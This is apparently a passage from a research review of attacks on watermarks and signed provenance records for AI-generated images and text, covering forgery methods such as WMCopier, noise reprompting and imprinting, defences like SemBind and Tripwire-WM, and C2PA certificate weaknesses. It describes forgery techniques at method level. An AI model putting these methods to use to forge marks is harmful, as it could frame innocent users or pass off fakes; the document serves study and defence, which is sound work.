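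The detector accepted the DWT-DCT forgeries more often than genuine marks, of which it recognised only 81 to 84 percent. DWT-DCT doesn't mark every image equally well, and Dong and colleagues had trained their model only on images whose messages could be read without error. As with text, an especially clear reading is not evidence that a mark is genuine.

Forged marks also survive some of the changes pictures go through online. After JPEG compression, the RivaGAN forgeries still had 85 to 97 percent of their bits right, compared with 97 to nearly 100 percent for genuine marks. Dong and colleagues found that this gap disappears once a genuine image has been slightly damaged, so it isn't a reliable way to catch forgeries.

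#### The result on Amazon's system

Amazon's watermark was the only one in these experiments in use on a commercial service. Dong and colleagues could test it because Amazon let the public use its detector, which Google did not do at the time. They generated 5,000 pictures with Amazon's Titan, which would have cost about $200 at the prices they quote, and put the forged mark on 400 other images. Amazon's detector found the watermark in 399 of them, nearly always with its highest confidence rating. It also attributed some real photographs to Titan.

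The researchers reported the problem to Amazon, which released an update on 28 March 2025. In a statement reproduced in the paper's appendix, Amazon says that the update "improves the watermark detection robustness" of Titan Image Generator and another image model, Nova Canvas. It adds that detection accuracy is unchanged and that customers don't need to do anything. Dong and colleagues say that they worked with Amazon on the solution, but they don't report attacking the updated system. The 399 successes therefore apply to the service before the update and don't show how well it has resisted forgery since.

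One possible defence is to vary the message. When Dong and colleagues had an open scheme pick one of 100 messages at random for each picture, the detector accepted 73 to 78 percent of the forgeries. When the forger had 20,000 marked images to learn from instead of 5,000, the share rose again to between 93 and 96 percent. They estimated that generating that many images would cost about $800, so this defence makes forgery more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

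### Forging with one marked image

WMCopier is much less practical if the provider puts a different message in each customer's watermark, because a forger would struggle to find thousands of pictures with the same message. But a forger who wants to frame a particular customer may need only one picture that the customer has posted.

Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, demonstrated a forging attack. They trained a network to score clean photographs higher than copies with artificial waves, lines or noise added. The training used no real watermarks, but the network learned to recognize unnatural patterns in pictures. They could then use it to estimate the watermark in one marked image and add that estimate to another picture. The trained network needs no adjustment for a new watermark.

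The researchers tested the attack on four open pixel watermarking schemes and compared it with two attacks that need more material. The table shows the percentage of message bits that were decoded correctly. Random guessing would get 50 percent.

| Watermark | One marked image | Average of 100 images | Warfare, trained on 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIN | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| MBRS | 83% | 91% | 50% |
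| Video Seal | 83% | 59% | 74% |
| TrustMark | 61% | 61% | 53% |

These figures measure how much of the hidden message matches, not how often a detector accepts the forgery, and their meaning depends on the message's length. MBRS hides 256 bits. An unmarked picture would match 128 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 8, while the average forgery matched about 212. That is more than ten standard deviations above chance, so a detector would accept it at any usual false positive rate. Souček and colleagues found that forgeries of TrustMark scored only somewhat above chance.

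A pixel mark is easier to copy when its encoder or decoder takes little account of the picture. CIN and MBRS add nearly the same pattern to every picture that carries a given message. If a forger averages many such pictures, their contents blur together and the pattern remains. Video Seal, which some of the same researchers developed, adapts its pattern to each picture, so averaging fails. But its decoder mostly ignores the picture, so it accepts a pattern made for a different one. TrustMark's encoder and decoder both seem to take the picture into account.

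An encoder that adapts to the picture is therefore not enough to bind a watermark to its image. Souček and colleagues recommend explicitly training the decoder to reject watermarks from other images.

Their attack can blur fine natural textures such as the surface of water, and on some watermarking schemes its forgeries differ from the originals more than WMCopier's do. Both papers measure how visible the changes are mainly by an automatic comparison of pixels, which Gowal and colleagues consider no substitute for human judges. A forgery that passes a detector might still look odd to a careful viewer.

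### Copying the starting noise

Neither WMCopier nor the one-image attack on pixel marks works on marks in the starting noise. When Dong and colleagues tried WMCopier on Tree-Ring, the detector accepted 3 to 6 percent of the forgeries, about the same as the 5 percent of unmarked images it accepts at that threshold. They concluded that semantic watermarks such as Tree-Ring were a promising defence, because the mark is closely tied to what the picture shows.

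That tie is weaker than it sounds, because the mark is in the noise, and the same noise with a different prompt gives a different picture. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024), Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues had already used this to forge both Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading watermarks from one marked image.

The attack is possible because inversion doesn't require the provider's secret key. The key determines the watermark pattern, and the detector needs it to recognise that pattern, but anyone with the picture and a diffusion model can recover the noise. A forger can then copy all of the noise, including the pattern, without knowing which part is the watermark.

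Keeping the provider's model private does not prevent this. Müller and colleagues showed that a forger can use an unrelated public model, even one with a different architecture and a different way of compressing images. The inversion is then less accurate, but a detector that allows for errors in its own estimates will also allow for some of the forger's errors.

#### Reprompting and imprinting

Müller and colleagues used the recovered noise in two ways. One is *reprompting*, in which the forger generates a new picture from the noise with any prompt. The new picture looks nothing like the victim's image but carries the victim's watermark. This works only for AI-generated pictures, so it suits someone who wants to blame a customer or provider for an abusive image.

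In *imprinting*, the forger slightly alters an existing picture until the noise recovered by inversion resembles the marked noise. If the picture is a real photograph, it could then test as AI-generated. Imprinting takes roughly a hundred times as much computing per image as reprompting, and it can visibly degrade the picture.

Tamim, Toufique and Islam (2026), in *Forging Tree-Ring*, repeated the reprompting attack as a student project on free online hardware. The detector found the watermark in all six genuine marked images, five of the six forgeries and none of the six clean images. Each forgery took about five and a half minutes. Six attempts with a single key are too few to estimate a success rate, because five out of six is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 36 percent to over 99 percent. But the attack needs neither a large budget nor the original researchers' equipment.

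Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models*, present Plug-and-Plant, an attack that forges watermarks on real photographs using existing AI tools for sharpening or restoring pictures. Such a tool redraws a photograph with a diffusion model, and the attack makes it start from the victim's noise. Zhu and colleagues report that the attack is up to 50 times faster than existing methods and produces better image quality than imprinting.

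Researchers tested forgeries on 24 combinations of image models, photo collections and watermarks, with detection rates of up to 100 percent. For Gaussian Shading on the open model Stable Diffusion XL, the detector also matched 99 to 100 percent of the forgeries to the intended victim. If a provider suspended accounts based on such a match, it would suspend an innocent customer.

#### How secure noise-based marks are

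The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes marking images during generation as more secure than marking finished ones. The reprompting attack is strong evidence against that as a general rule, because it lets a forger copy Tree-Ring, a watermark added during generation, from a single marked image.

*Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) argues mathematically that the mismatch between the forger's model and the provider's always leaves some distortion in the copied noise. In the small experiment by Tamim and colleagues, forgeries also generally matched the watermark pattern better than unwatermarked images did, but less well than genuinely watermarked ones. A detector that looked for this distortion might catch forgeries that pass an ordinary threshold.

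All these attacks on noise-based marks were laboratory demonstrations against open research schemes. They would matter to the public if a large provider adopted such a scheme, but they don't show whether someone can forge a mark that a company adds after the image is generated.

### SynthID and the companies that use it

SynthID marks finished pixels. Gowal and colleagues, who built the system, write that a separate encoder adds the watermark after the image is generated, though some descriptions differ, including the survey by Cao and colleagues, which says that Google embeds it during generation. Reprompting and imprinting therefore don't apply to SynthID directly, and a forger would have to attempt something closer to WMCopier or the one-image attack.

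Gowal and colleagues train separate solutions for detecting a mark and for reading a hidden message that can distinguish between models, users or services. They consider perfect security impossible and try to make important attacks difficult and resource-intensive, especially for outsiders with limited information and computing power. It is hard to judge from outside whether they have succeeded against forgery, because neither WMCopier nor the one-image attack was tested on SynthID.

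The question matters more now that other companies use the mark. Mentat's *SynthID's truce* reports that OpenAI agreed in May 2026 to put SynthID in every image from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. It also lists Nvidia's video tool, the audio company ElevenLabs and the Korean company Kakao as users. By October, Google's public detector could recognise media from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia models (Voss, 2026, *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*). Apple's models were to follow "soon" (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*).

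When companies share a detector, honest users no longer have to guess which company's tool to try. Forgers also have more reason to attack the scheme, because more people will believe the detector's result. A forgery of one company's mark may also work for another's, depending on how much the companies share, such as the encoder and its keys.

### The April 2026 dispute over SynthID

In April 2026 a software developer claimed to have worked out how SynthID marks images, and to be able to strip the mark from AI pictures or insert it into other works. Weatherbed covered the claim and Google's response for the technology site The Verge in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, and answered the headline's question with "Kind of, but not really."

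The developer's evidence concerned removing the watermark. It included a picture before and after an attempt to weaken the mark enough to fool detectors, and the two versions looked only slightly different. The developer admitted being unable to delete the mark entirely and said the best result was to confuse the decoder until "it gives up". If this worked reliably, it would be enough for someone who wants to hide an AI image's origin. Weatherbed had not tried the tool and couldn't vouch for it.

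Google rejected the claim. Its spokesperson, Myriam Khan, told The Verge that it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks". This leaves open whether the tool can remove some watermarks. The quoted statement also doesn't mention inserting them, the part of the claim that matters for framing someone.

The Verge's report doesn't show a test of inserting the watermark either. A convincing test would use a set of ordinary photographs in which Google's detector finds no watermark before the treatment and finds one afterwards. Such a test was possible by then, because users of Google's Gemini app had been able to check images for SynthID since November 2025 (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). Without one, the developer's claim justifies testing whether SynthID can be forged, but not believing that anyone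 has done it.

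## Watermarks that expose a forgery

A watermark should survive compression or blurring but fail when someone moves it to a different picture. These aims conflict because the detector registers both changes as damage to the hidden pattern. With a noise-based mark, compressing the picture and copying the noise into a forgery both make the recovered noise differ slightly from the original. A scheme that tolerates more ordinary damage therefore also accepts more forgeries. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SemBind* that a stricter detection threshold does little against forgers.

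Content binding lets the detector also check whether the mark belongs to this particular picture. This requires a short description of the picture that stays the same after compression but changes when someone replaces the content. *IRIS* (2026), which proposes one such scheme, calls these "opposite sensitivity requirements" a central difficulty. Another difficulty is that the provider puts a noise-based mark in place before the picture exists, so there is nothing to describe yet.

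### Why an undetectable mark can still be copied

Some noise-based watermarks are called undetectable, meaning that nobody without the key can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones with any practical amount of computing, even after collecting many of them. The key holder can still detect the mark. Two such schemes are the PRC watermark, named after its pseudorandom code, and Gaussian Shading++, a successor to Gaussian Shading. Both write the mark into the signs (positive or negative) of the numbers in the starting noise. The signs look random and are new for every picture, so a forger who averages thousands of pictures finds no shared pattern.

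This stops outsiders from reading the mark, but they can still copy it, just as anyone can photocopy a letter in a code they don't understand. In reprompting and imprinting, the forger recovers the noise of one marked picture and reuses all of it. In *Reject and Report*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried both attacks on the two undetectable schemes, using prompts from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. When the forger had the same image model as the provider, the detectors accepted 96 to 97 percent of the reprompting forgeries and 99 to 100 percent of the imprinting ones.

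### SemBind

Zhang and colleagues solve the timing problem by generating an extra picture from the customer's prompt. A private neural network reduces this picture to a code, which is a string of bits. Because of its training, the network gives nearly identical codes to pictures from the same prompt and unrelated codes to pictures from different prompts. The code determines which noise values have their signs reversed, and the provider generates the released picture from the altered noise.

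The detector computes the code again from the picture it is checking and undoes the reversals. If the picture still shows the same thing, the watermark reappears. If a forger has moved the noise to new content, the detector reverses the wrong signs and mostly scrambles the watermark. The provider chooses how much of the noise to treat this way. A larger share makes forgery harder but also makes the watermark more fragile, because ordinary processing can change a few bits of the code.

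In the MS-COCO tests by Wang and colleagues, SemBind reduced the share of forgeries accepted as genuine to between 17 and 46 percent for reprompting and between 17 and 55 percent for imprinting. That is a large improvement, but a forger who can try several times would still get through. SemBind also lowered the watermark's detection rate on blurred genuine pictures by up to 24 percentage points.

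The design in *Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework via Latent Coordinate Sign Clamping* (2026) makes this trade-off explicit. It uses 317 positions in the noise. The mode meant for maximum robustness stores only a 32-bit user number. The anti-forgery mode gives the user number 189 positions and uses the other 128 for a 16-bit fingerprint of the picture, which leaves less room to repeat the user number as a safeguard against damage.

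### Tripwire-WM

Wang and colleagues found room for the fingerprint elsewhere. Each number in the starting noise has a magnitude as well as a sign, and the undetectable schemes use only the signs. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the open image model in most of their tests, that leaves 16,384 magnitudes that carry no information. Their scheme, Tripwire-WM, works as follows:

1. The software writes a serial number, which it never uses twice, into the signs with PRC or Gaussian Shading++.
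2. From the serial number and a secret key, it computes a set of reference magnitudes. It makes a draft picture from these magnitudes and the signs.
3. A private neural network reduces the draft to a 128-bit fingerprint of what it shows. This is the commitment.
4. An error-correcting code spreads the commitment over all 16,384 positions, and a string of secret random bits disguises it. Each position now has one bit. If the bit is 0, the reference magnitude stays. If it is 1, the software swaps the magnitude for its mirror image.
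5. The software generates the released picture from the signs and the new magnitudes.

The mirror image of a magnitude *a* is:

Flip(a) = F⁻¹(1 − F(a))

Here F(*a*) is the share of magnitudes that are smaller than *a*. A magnitude of 0.13 is larger than about 10 percent of the others, so the software swaps it for 1.64, which is larger than about 90 percent. The swap makes small values large and large values small but keeps the overall mix the same, so the commitment doesn't make the mark any easier to detect without the key. The main drawback is the extra time, since making two pictures instead of one took 6 seconds rather than 3.

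To check a picture, the detector recovers the noise and reads the serial number from the signs. It uses the serial number and the key to get the reference magnitudes, which it needs to read the commitment. It then computes a new fingerprint from the picture and compares it with the commitment. In a reprompting or imprinting forgery, the commitment still describes the picture the forger copied from.

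#### Four verdicts

| Verdict | What the detector finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | The mark is present and the commitment fits the picture | Accepted |
| Unwatermarked | No mark | Rejected, no alert |
| Unverified | The mark is present but the commitment is unreadable, usually after heavy processing | Rejected, no alert |
| Forged | The mark is present, but the commitment describes other content or someone has replaced the magnitudes | Rejected, with an alert |

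SemBind can only accept or reject an image. When it rejects a forgery, the result looks the same as for an ordinary photograph that never had a watermark, so the provider doesn't learn that someone is attacking. An alert to the forgery gives the provider a reason to investigate, change its keys or warn platforms. It also helps whoever the forger tried to frame, because the provider can say that someone copied its mark, which is stronger than saying it found no mark.

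The serial number also shows which picture the forger copied. This lead needs careful handling, because the customer who made that picture may have done nothing except post it online. A forgery also copies any user number in the mark. Wang and colleagues would attribute a picture to a user only when the verdict is "watermarked".

#### Results

The table shows the MS-COCO results, in percent, for a forger who has the provider's own image model. Each range covers the two underlying watermarks.

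| Defence | Genuine pictures accepted | Reprompting forgeries accepted | Reprompting forgeries reported | Imprinting forgeries accepted | Imprinting forgeries reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 95.6–96.9 | — | 99–100 | — |
| SemBind | 99.9–100 | 16.9–46.2 | — | 17–55 | — |
| G-Cos | 99.3–99.7 | 72.9–76.3 | 19.7–24.0 | 97–98 | 2–3 |
| Tripwire-WM | 99.0–99.6 | 1.4–1.8 | 93.9–94.3 | 0 | 100 |

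Imprinting forgeries take so much computing that there were only 100 for each watermark. Zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 4 percent.

G-Cos, a separate anomaly test, builds on the finding in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* that copying the noise always distorts it. It measures how far the recovered noise has drifted from the noise expected from the key. A forger with a good image model causes little drift, so the test caught at most 24 percent of the reprompting forgeries. It also flagged 96.8 to 98.0 percent of blurred genuine pictures as forged, because ordinary blurring causes a lot of drift. Tripwire-WM raised a false alarm on at most 1 percent of genuine pictures, whether blurred, compressed or processed in other ways.

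On clean genuine pictures, Tripwire-WM's alert rate was 0.4 to 1.0 percent, or 4,000 to 10,000 false alerts per million, which is still high for a large service. If a million genuine pictures and 1,000 reprompting forgeries passed through the detector, it would flag about 940 of the forgeries, but most of its alerts would be false. A provider could treat an alert as a reason to look more closely, but not as proof against the person who submitted the picture.

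Tripwire-WM did less well on a second set of prompts, which were less like the captions its fingerprint network was trained on. It accepted 10.0 to 13.4 percent of the reprompting forgeries in that set. Forgeries passed more often when the forged picture was more similar to the original, with acceptance rising from about 4 percent when the two prompts had little in common to about a quarter when they were closest.

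The fingerprint distinguishes a dog from a cat but can't separate two different dogs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a forgery would pass if it showed the same scene with a different individual. This is a serious gap in protection against false accusations, because a forger might take a harmless AI picture of a man in a street and replace him with a named politician.

#### What has to stay secret

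Tripwire-WM relies on two secrets, the watermark key and the fingerprint network, but only the key has the usual mathematical protection. The provider therefore has to hide the network's settings and which publicly available image-recognition models it builds on. Outsiders must also not be able to query the detector freely, because its answers would reveal how the network behaves. This fits poorly with public checking services like Google's, and Wang and colleagues say an open detector would have to limit queries.

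They also tested forgers who know the design. One kind tries to avoid the alert by altering the magnitudes so that the commitment can't be read. This would have worked up to 95 percent of the time without an extra check, in which the detector uses the serial number to predict roughly which magnitudes should be large. Heavy processing leaves some of this pattern in place, while replacing the magnitudes usually destroys it. With the check, at most 2.4 percent of these forgeries were marked "unverified", except in one variant that preserves the pattern, where 13.6 percent were. None of these methods got more forgeries accepted than plain reprompting.

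A forger can also make small changes to the picture to mislead the fingerprint network. Forgers who guessed one of the three public models the network builds on got at most 9.2 percent of their forgeries accepted. Those who knew all three reached 60.2 percent, and those who had the network itself reached 82.6 percent. An additional test, which lightly cleans the picture and checks whether its fingerprint changes, stopped all of these attacks. Wang and colleagues don't count this test among the scheme's guarantees, because researchers have defeated similar cleaning methods with attacks designed against them.

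### SynthID's defences

Tripwire-WM is a research system for noise-based marks, so it can't simply be added to SynthID, which marks the finished image. Gowal and colleagues describe several of their own measures against forgery, but their main published results are about image quality and robustness.

The most direct defence is to make the watermark depend on the picture. The system is penalised during training when a watermark taken from one picture also works on another. Souček and colleagues recommend something similar after their attack, which needs only one watermarked image. This defence could be effective, but there is no public figure for how often a SynthID watermark fails when copied to another picture.

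They also control how much the pattern varies. Repeating a request with the same prompt and random seed should produce an identical picture, watermark included. Otherwise an attacker could compare two copies and see where the patterns differ. Pictures that are merely similar should get clearly different patterns, so that an attacker can't predict them. The system can also leave some pictures unmarked, such as nearly blank ones.

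The detector can also abstain. It computes two p-values for a picture's score, one against a collection of unmarked pictures and one against a collection of marked ones. If the score would be unusual for an unmarked picture but normal for a marked one, the detector reports a watermark. If the evidence doesn't clearly favour either answer, it can abstain. It can also abstain when several different hidden messages fit the same picture, which is often a sign of tampering. Abstaining protects people whose pictures score near the threshold, but it would do little against forgeries that score as strongly as those of Dong and colleagues.

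A stronger measure is for the provider to store a short numerical summary of each picture its models generate. To pass the check, a suspect picture must contain the right watermark and also match one of the summaries. A real photograph with a forged watermark would normally fail, because the models never generated it. Gowal and colleagues say they explored this combination, but they don't say that Google uses it. Storage is expensive, and chance matches become more common as the collection grows, so the provider would have to delete old summaries. The check could then no longer confirm that the models had generated a picture from the deleted period.

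#### Old marks stay in circulation

A provider can update its detector at any time, but it can't recall pictures that people have already downloaded. Gowal and colleagues therefore consider it more important to fix weaknesses in the encoder before release. If an encoder's patterns prove easy to copy, a new encoder protects only new pictures. The detector still has to recognise the old mark, and a forger can keep copying it.

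Dong and colleagues reproduce Amazon's statement about its March 2025 update. In the statement, Amazon doesn't say whether new pictures carry a different mark, or what happens when someone copies the mark from an older picture.

### Traces of forgery in text

For text, the provider can look for signs that a forger had to guess. Forgers who learn a green-list watermark from samples know it best for common phrases. Suppose their samples contain "in the morning" hundreds of times and "in the quarry" once. They can work out whether "morning" is green after "in the", but they have to guess for "quarry". The provider has the key, so it can compute the colour of both words. Forged text should therefore have more of its green words in common phrases than genuine text does.

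*Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. The test measures whether short phrases in the suspect text that are more common in a large collection of web text are also more likely to end in a green word. Genuine text can also show this correlation, because the watermark has little effect where only one word fits, and such phrases are often common. To allow for this, the provider has its own model write a comparison text from the first 25 tokens of the suspect text, then checks whether the correlation differs between the two texts.

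The table shows the percentage of forgeries that the test caught when set to wrongly flag 1 percent of genuine texts as forgeries. "Stealing" is the word-counting method of Jovanović and colleagues, and "Distillation" is the imitating model of Gu and colleagues.

| Forgery method | Preceding tokens that set the green list | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
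| Stealing | 1 | 62 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Stealing | 2 | 16 | 37 | 73 | 91 |
| Distillation | 1 | 48 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| Distillation | 2 | 57 | 91 | 100 | 100 |

The test needs a lot of text. It often misses a forged article of 500 tokens, and a single defamatory paragraph would be even harder to detect. But the provider can join several texts from the same source, as Gloaguen and colleagues did in their experiments, so the test is better suited to exposing a campaign than a single forgery.

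It is also a poor defence against small edits to genuine output. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the false alarm rate stayed under control when people had edited the watermarked text. This protects honest editors, but also someone who changes "safe" to "dangerous". The experiments did not include DITTO or RLSpoofer, and they expect that forgers who adapt their learning could avoid leaving these traces.

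### Digital signatures in text

A digital signature can reveal small edits to a text. The provider signs the text with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. Changing the signed text makes the signature invalid. Publishing the public key doesn't help a forger, because it can't be used to make signatures.

Hiding the signature in the words and keeping it intact is difficult. Milis and colleagues discuss two methods by Fairoze and colleagues that do this. In one, the check works only if an unbroken stretch of the text survives, so light editing throughout can destroy the proof of origin. The other becomes impractical when the model has few words to choose from.

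Bileve, another scheme for text, combines a signature with a statistical watermark. According to Wang and colleagues, it classifies a text as tampered with if the watermark is present but the signature is invalid. It would classify the medicine example this way, because changing "safe" to "dangerous" breaks the signature but leaves most of the watermark. Correcting a spelling mistake would also break the signature, so this classification doesn't show that anyone meant harm. Bileve also changes how often the model chooses particular words, which SynthID-Text avoids on average.

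### Using several keys

Providers can also make forgery harder by using more than one key. In the proposal by Milis and colleagues to publish half of the watermark, the software randomly uses either a public or a private key for each token. In genuine text, the two keys should produce about equally strong signals. A forger who uses the public detector to choose words strengthens only the public signal, so the provider can test whether the imbalance is larger than chance would explain. In their tests, the strongest forgery method passed the ordinary watermark test on almost every text, but the imbalance exposed most of these forgeries. The imbalance test is designed to detect misuse of the public detector, so a forger who changes one word in genuine output without consulting the detector would leave hardly any imbalance.

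*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark with several secret keys. The provider chooses one key at random for each answer, and the detector accepts a text only if it finds exactly one key's pattern. Forgers who learn from many answers pick up a mixture of the patterns, so the detector tends to find more than one in their texts.

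If a forgery triggers each of *r* keys independently with probability *p*, the chance that it triggers exactly one is:

P = r × p × (1 − p)^(r − 1)

The forger's chance of success is highest when p = 1/r. With four keys, it is at most (3/4)³, or 42 percent, however many samples the forger collects. Adding keys lowers this limit slowly, and never below 37 percent. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026), which offers the method as an optional extra, notes that the limit prevents near-certain success but still leaves the forger a far from negligible chance.

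The measured results were better than the limit. Aremu and colleagues tested a green-list watermark and counted a forgery as successful if the text passed the detector and was harmful. On one set of harmful requests, the forger succeeded 75 percent of the time with one key, 21 percent with four and 12 percent with eight.

Using four keys instead of one made detection only slightly less reliable in ordinary use. The detector missed 3 percent of genuine texts, compared with none for a single key, and paraphrasing removed the watermark about as often. But each extra key adds another chance of a false match, so the provider has to raise the detection threshold, which eventually makes the watermark less robust.

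Someone who combines paragraphs from different chatbot answers can accidentally produce a text that triggers several keys, so such a text isn't necessarily a forgery. Aremu and colleagues recommend that the detector display "multiple keys detected: requires review" instead of an accusation.

#### Attacks on randomly chosen keys

The 42 percent limit applies only if forgers can't sort their samples by key. Aremu and colleagues tested forgers who try to sort them. Given some samples labelled with the correct key, a forger could sort new ones with up to 92 percent accuracy and forge successfully 65 percent of the time. Without labels, forgers succeeded at most 62 percent of the time against Unigram, a scheme with one fixed green list per key, and 45 percent against a scheme whose lists change with the context. Success against the second scheme fell to about 1 percent or less when the forger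 didn't know how the provider had configured the watermark.

The sorting problem doesn't affect a forger who needs only one sample. In a small image experiment, using four keys reduced the success rate from 100 to 2 percent for an attack that averages many pictures. But Wang and colleagues point out that random keys can't stop someone from copying the noise of a single picture, because that noise carries just one key's mark. Genuine watermarked text with one word changed would also normally pass the watermark check.

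### Choosing the attack to fit the watermark

Researchers usually test removal and forgery separately. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes an attacker who reads the published design and chooses whichever attack it resists less. If the green list depends on the last few words, the attacker paraphrases the text to remove the mark. If the list is more stable, the attacker learns it and forges the mark. Every existing text watermark in the paper's comparison failed against one of these attacks.

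On one small open model, a forgery method that counted which words follow each context succeeded against SynthID-Text only 6 percent of the time, but paraphrasing removed 66 percent of the watermark's signal. DITTO, which works by imitation, did far better against SynthID-Text in creative writing, so a design that resists one forgery method may not resist another.

Carmona and colleagues propose a compromise called KeyedLex, which chooses the green list based only on the mix of parts of speech in the previous sentence. "The cat sat on the mat" and "The dog lay on the rug" therefore give the same list. Paraphrasing changes this mix less often than it changes words, and the detector also tries every list in case the mix has changed. Paraphrasing removed about half of KeyedLex's signal, compared with two thirds for the best alternative.

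That robustness also helps someone who makes a small edit to genuine text. "Safe" and "dangerous" are both adjectives, so replacing one with the other doesn't change the sentence's grammar, which determines the next sentence's green list. The edit removes at most one green word, while under the original green-list scheme it could remove two.

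## Signed records of origin and AI tags in metadata

A file can also carry its history as metadata, which is descriptive data stored alongside the content. Content Credentials, the main signed format, come from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Copying a signed record onto a different picture fails, although copying a watermark often works. The weak points of signed records are who can sign them and what the signer claims.

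### How a signed record works

A camera, an editing program or an AI service makes the record, and a checking tool called a validator reads it.

1. The software lists its claims about the file, such as which device or AI system made it, when, and what edits followed.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if even one pixel changes, and puts the hash in the record. This ties the record to that file.
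3. It signs the record with a private key, so that anyone with the public key can detect later changes.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to a particular company or product.
5. The validator recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks for the certificate authority on a list of trusted authorities.

If someone later edits the picture in a program that supports the format, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one. The signatures rely on the same kind of certificate that web browsers use to check that they have reached the right site. This system of trust is decades old (C2PA, 2025).

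### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed these claims about this file, not that the claims are true. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write that trust in the content depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer. According to C2PA, the signer is the device or software that made the record, so a camera maker's name on a signature doesn't mean that anyone at the company has looked at the picture.

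A signer can mislead by leaving something out. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, generated images with AI and gave them signed records that described them as edited in a photo program, without mentioning AI. The signatures were valid because the standard doesn't require signers to disclose that AI made a picture. But the researchers had made their own certificate, which a validator that enforced the trust list would have rejected, so a convincing fake would need a signature from a listed product.

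Besides passing off fakes as real, signers can discredit a real photograph by falsely claiming in its signed record that AI made it. Young and colleagues consider this a particular risk on personal computers, where the owner can modify the program that writes the claims. They expect signing on such devices to produce some "non-AI content that is marked as synthetic".

### Unsigned AI tags

Most metadata is unsigned. Cameras record settings, time and place in a format called Exif, and news organisations use fields defined by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC). One IPTC field gives the type of source, and one of its values means that a trained AI model made the picture. Honest AI companies can use this value to label their images. But anyone with a metadata editor can add it to a real photograph or delete it from an AI image, and the file won't show who did it.

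Some platforms have shown AI labels based on such tags, as Meta did with its "Made with AI" label in 2024. Someone who wants to discredit a news photograph can therefore add an AI tag to a copy and post it. Because the photographer's own file stays untagged, this harms the picture's credibility more than the photographer's account. Young and colleagues want platforms to separate signed from unsigned information, and warn that laws requiring platforms to display any standard metadata could spread manipulated tags.

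A signed record is harder to fake than an unsigned tag, which takes no skill to change. Rita El Khoury, a reporter for Android Authority, tried to make an AI-edited picture from a Google Pixel 10 phone look like an untouched photo, and to make a real photo look edited. Her basic attempts all failed, although she could easily remove the record. A skilled attacker might have done better.

### Certificates in someone else's name

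Neal Krawetz, a forensic researcher who runs the Hacker Factor blog, has criticised C2PA for years. In his slides for a 2024 talk, *Authenticity from the attacker's perspective*, he announces a live demonstration of how to make "an authenticated C2PA forgery" in under a minute. He also lists what people who rely on the system have to trust, including that the metadata is accurate, that the certificate went to an authorised source and that the checking tools work properly.

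Krawetz's blog post *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates* explains that people can make their own certificate and put any name in it, including that of a company that has never held one. A certificate authority is supposed to check the name, so the system only works if validators reject certificates from unknown authorities. Krawetz found that different tools gave different results for the same certificates. He wrote that C2PA could be "trivially used to create false attribution, impersonations, and propaganda".

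Falsely putting a respected company's name on a fake can make it more believable, and the innocent company gets the blame when someone exposes the fake. Krawetz's examples are demonstrations, not reports of attacks on real victims.

#### The trust list and the conformance programme

C2PA's main remedy is an official list of trusted certificate authorities. An interim list had already been set up, partly to stop unknown signers from appearing as valid on C2PA's Verify website. Under the new rules, authorities on the official list issue certificates to products that have passed the C2PA Conformance Programme. The programme had a soft launch in June 2025, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026.

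Conforming validators must check the official list, so a home-made certificate in a famous company's name should fail. But honest camera and software makers who haven't yet joined the programme also lack a recognised signature, and the blogger Sean Goedecke expects it will be many years before all images use C2PA. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* page, the changeover is also unfinished because the Verify website still uses the interim list.

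C2PA says products must meet "stringent technical and security requirements" to earn a conformance certificate. But *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that certification relied largely on what makers reported about their own products, and that nobody examined the source code or tested how the products worked. The study covered an early version of the programme, and later versions may be stricter. However, it also found that conforming validators contradicted each other about the same file, which careful testing should have caught.

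### Nikon's signing flaw

In late August 2025, Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera through a new authenticity service, aimed mainly at media organisations and creators whose work needs a high level of trust. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported a flaw, discovered by the photographer Adam Horshack, that let the camera sign a picture containing image data from a camera that lacked the feature. Nikon suspended the service, according to a notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025).

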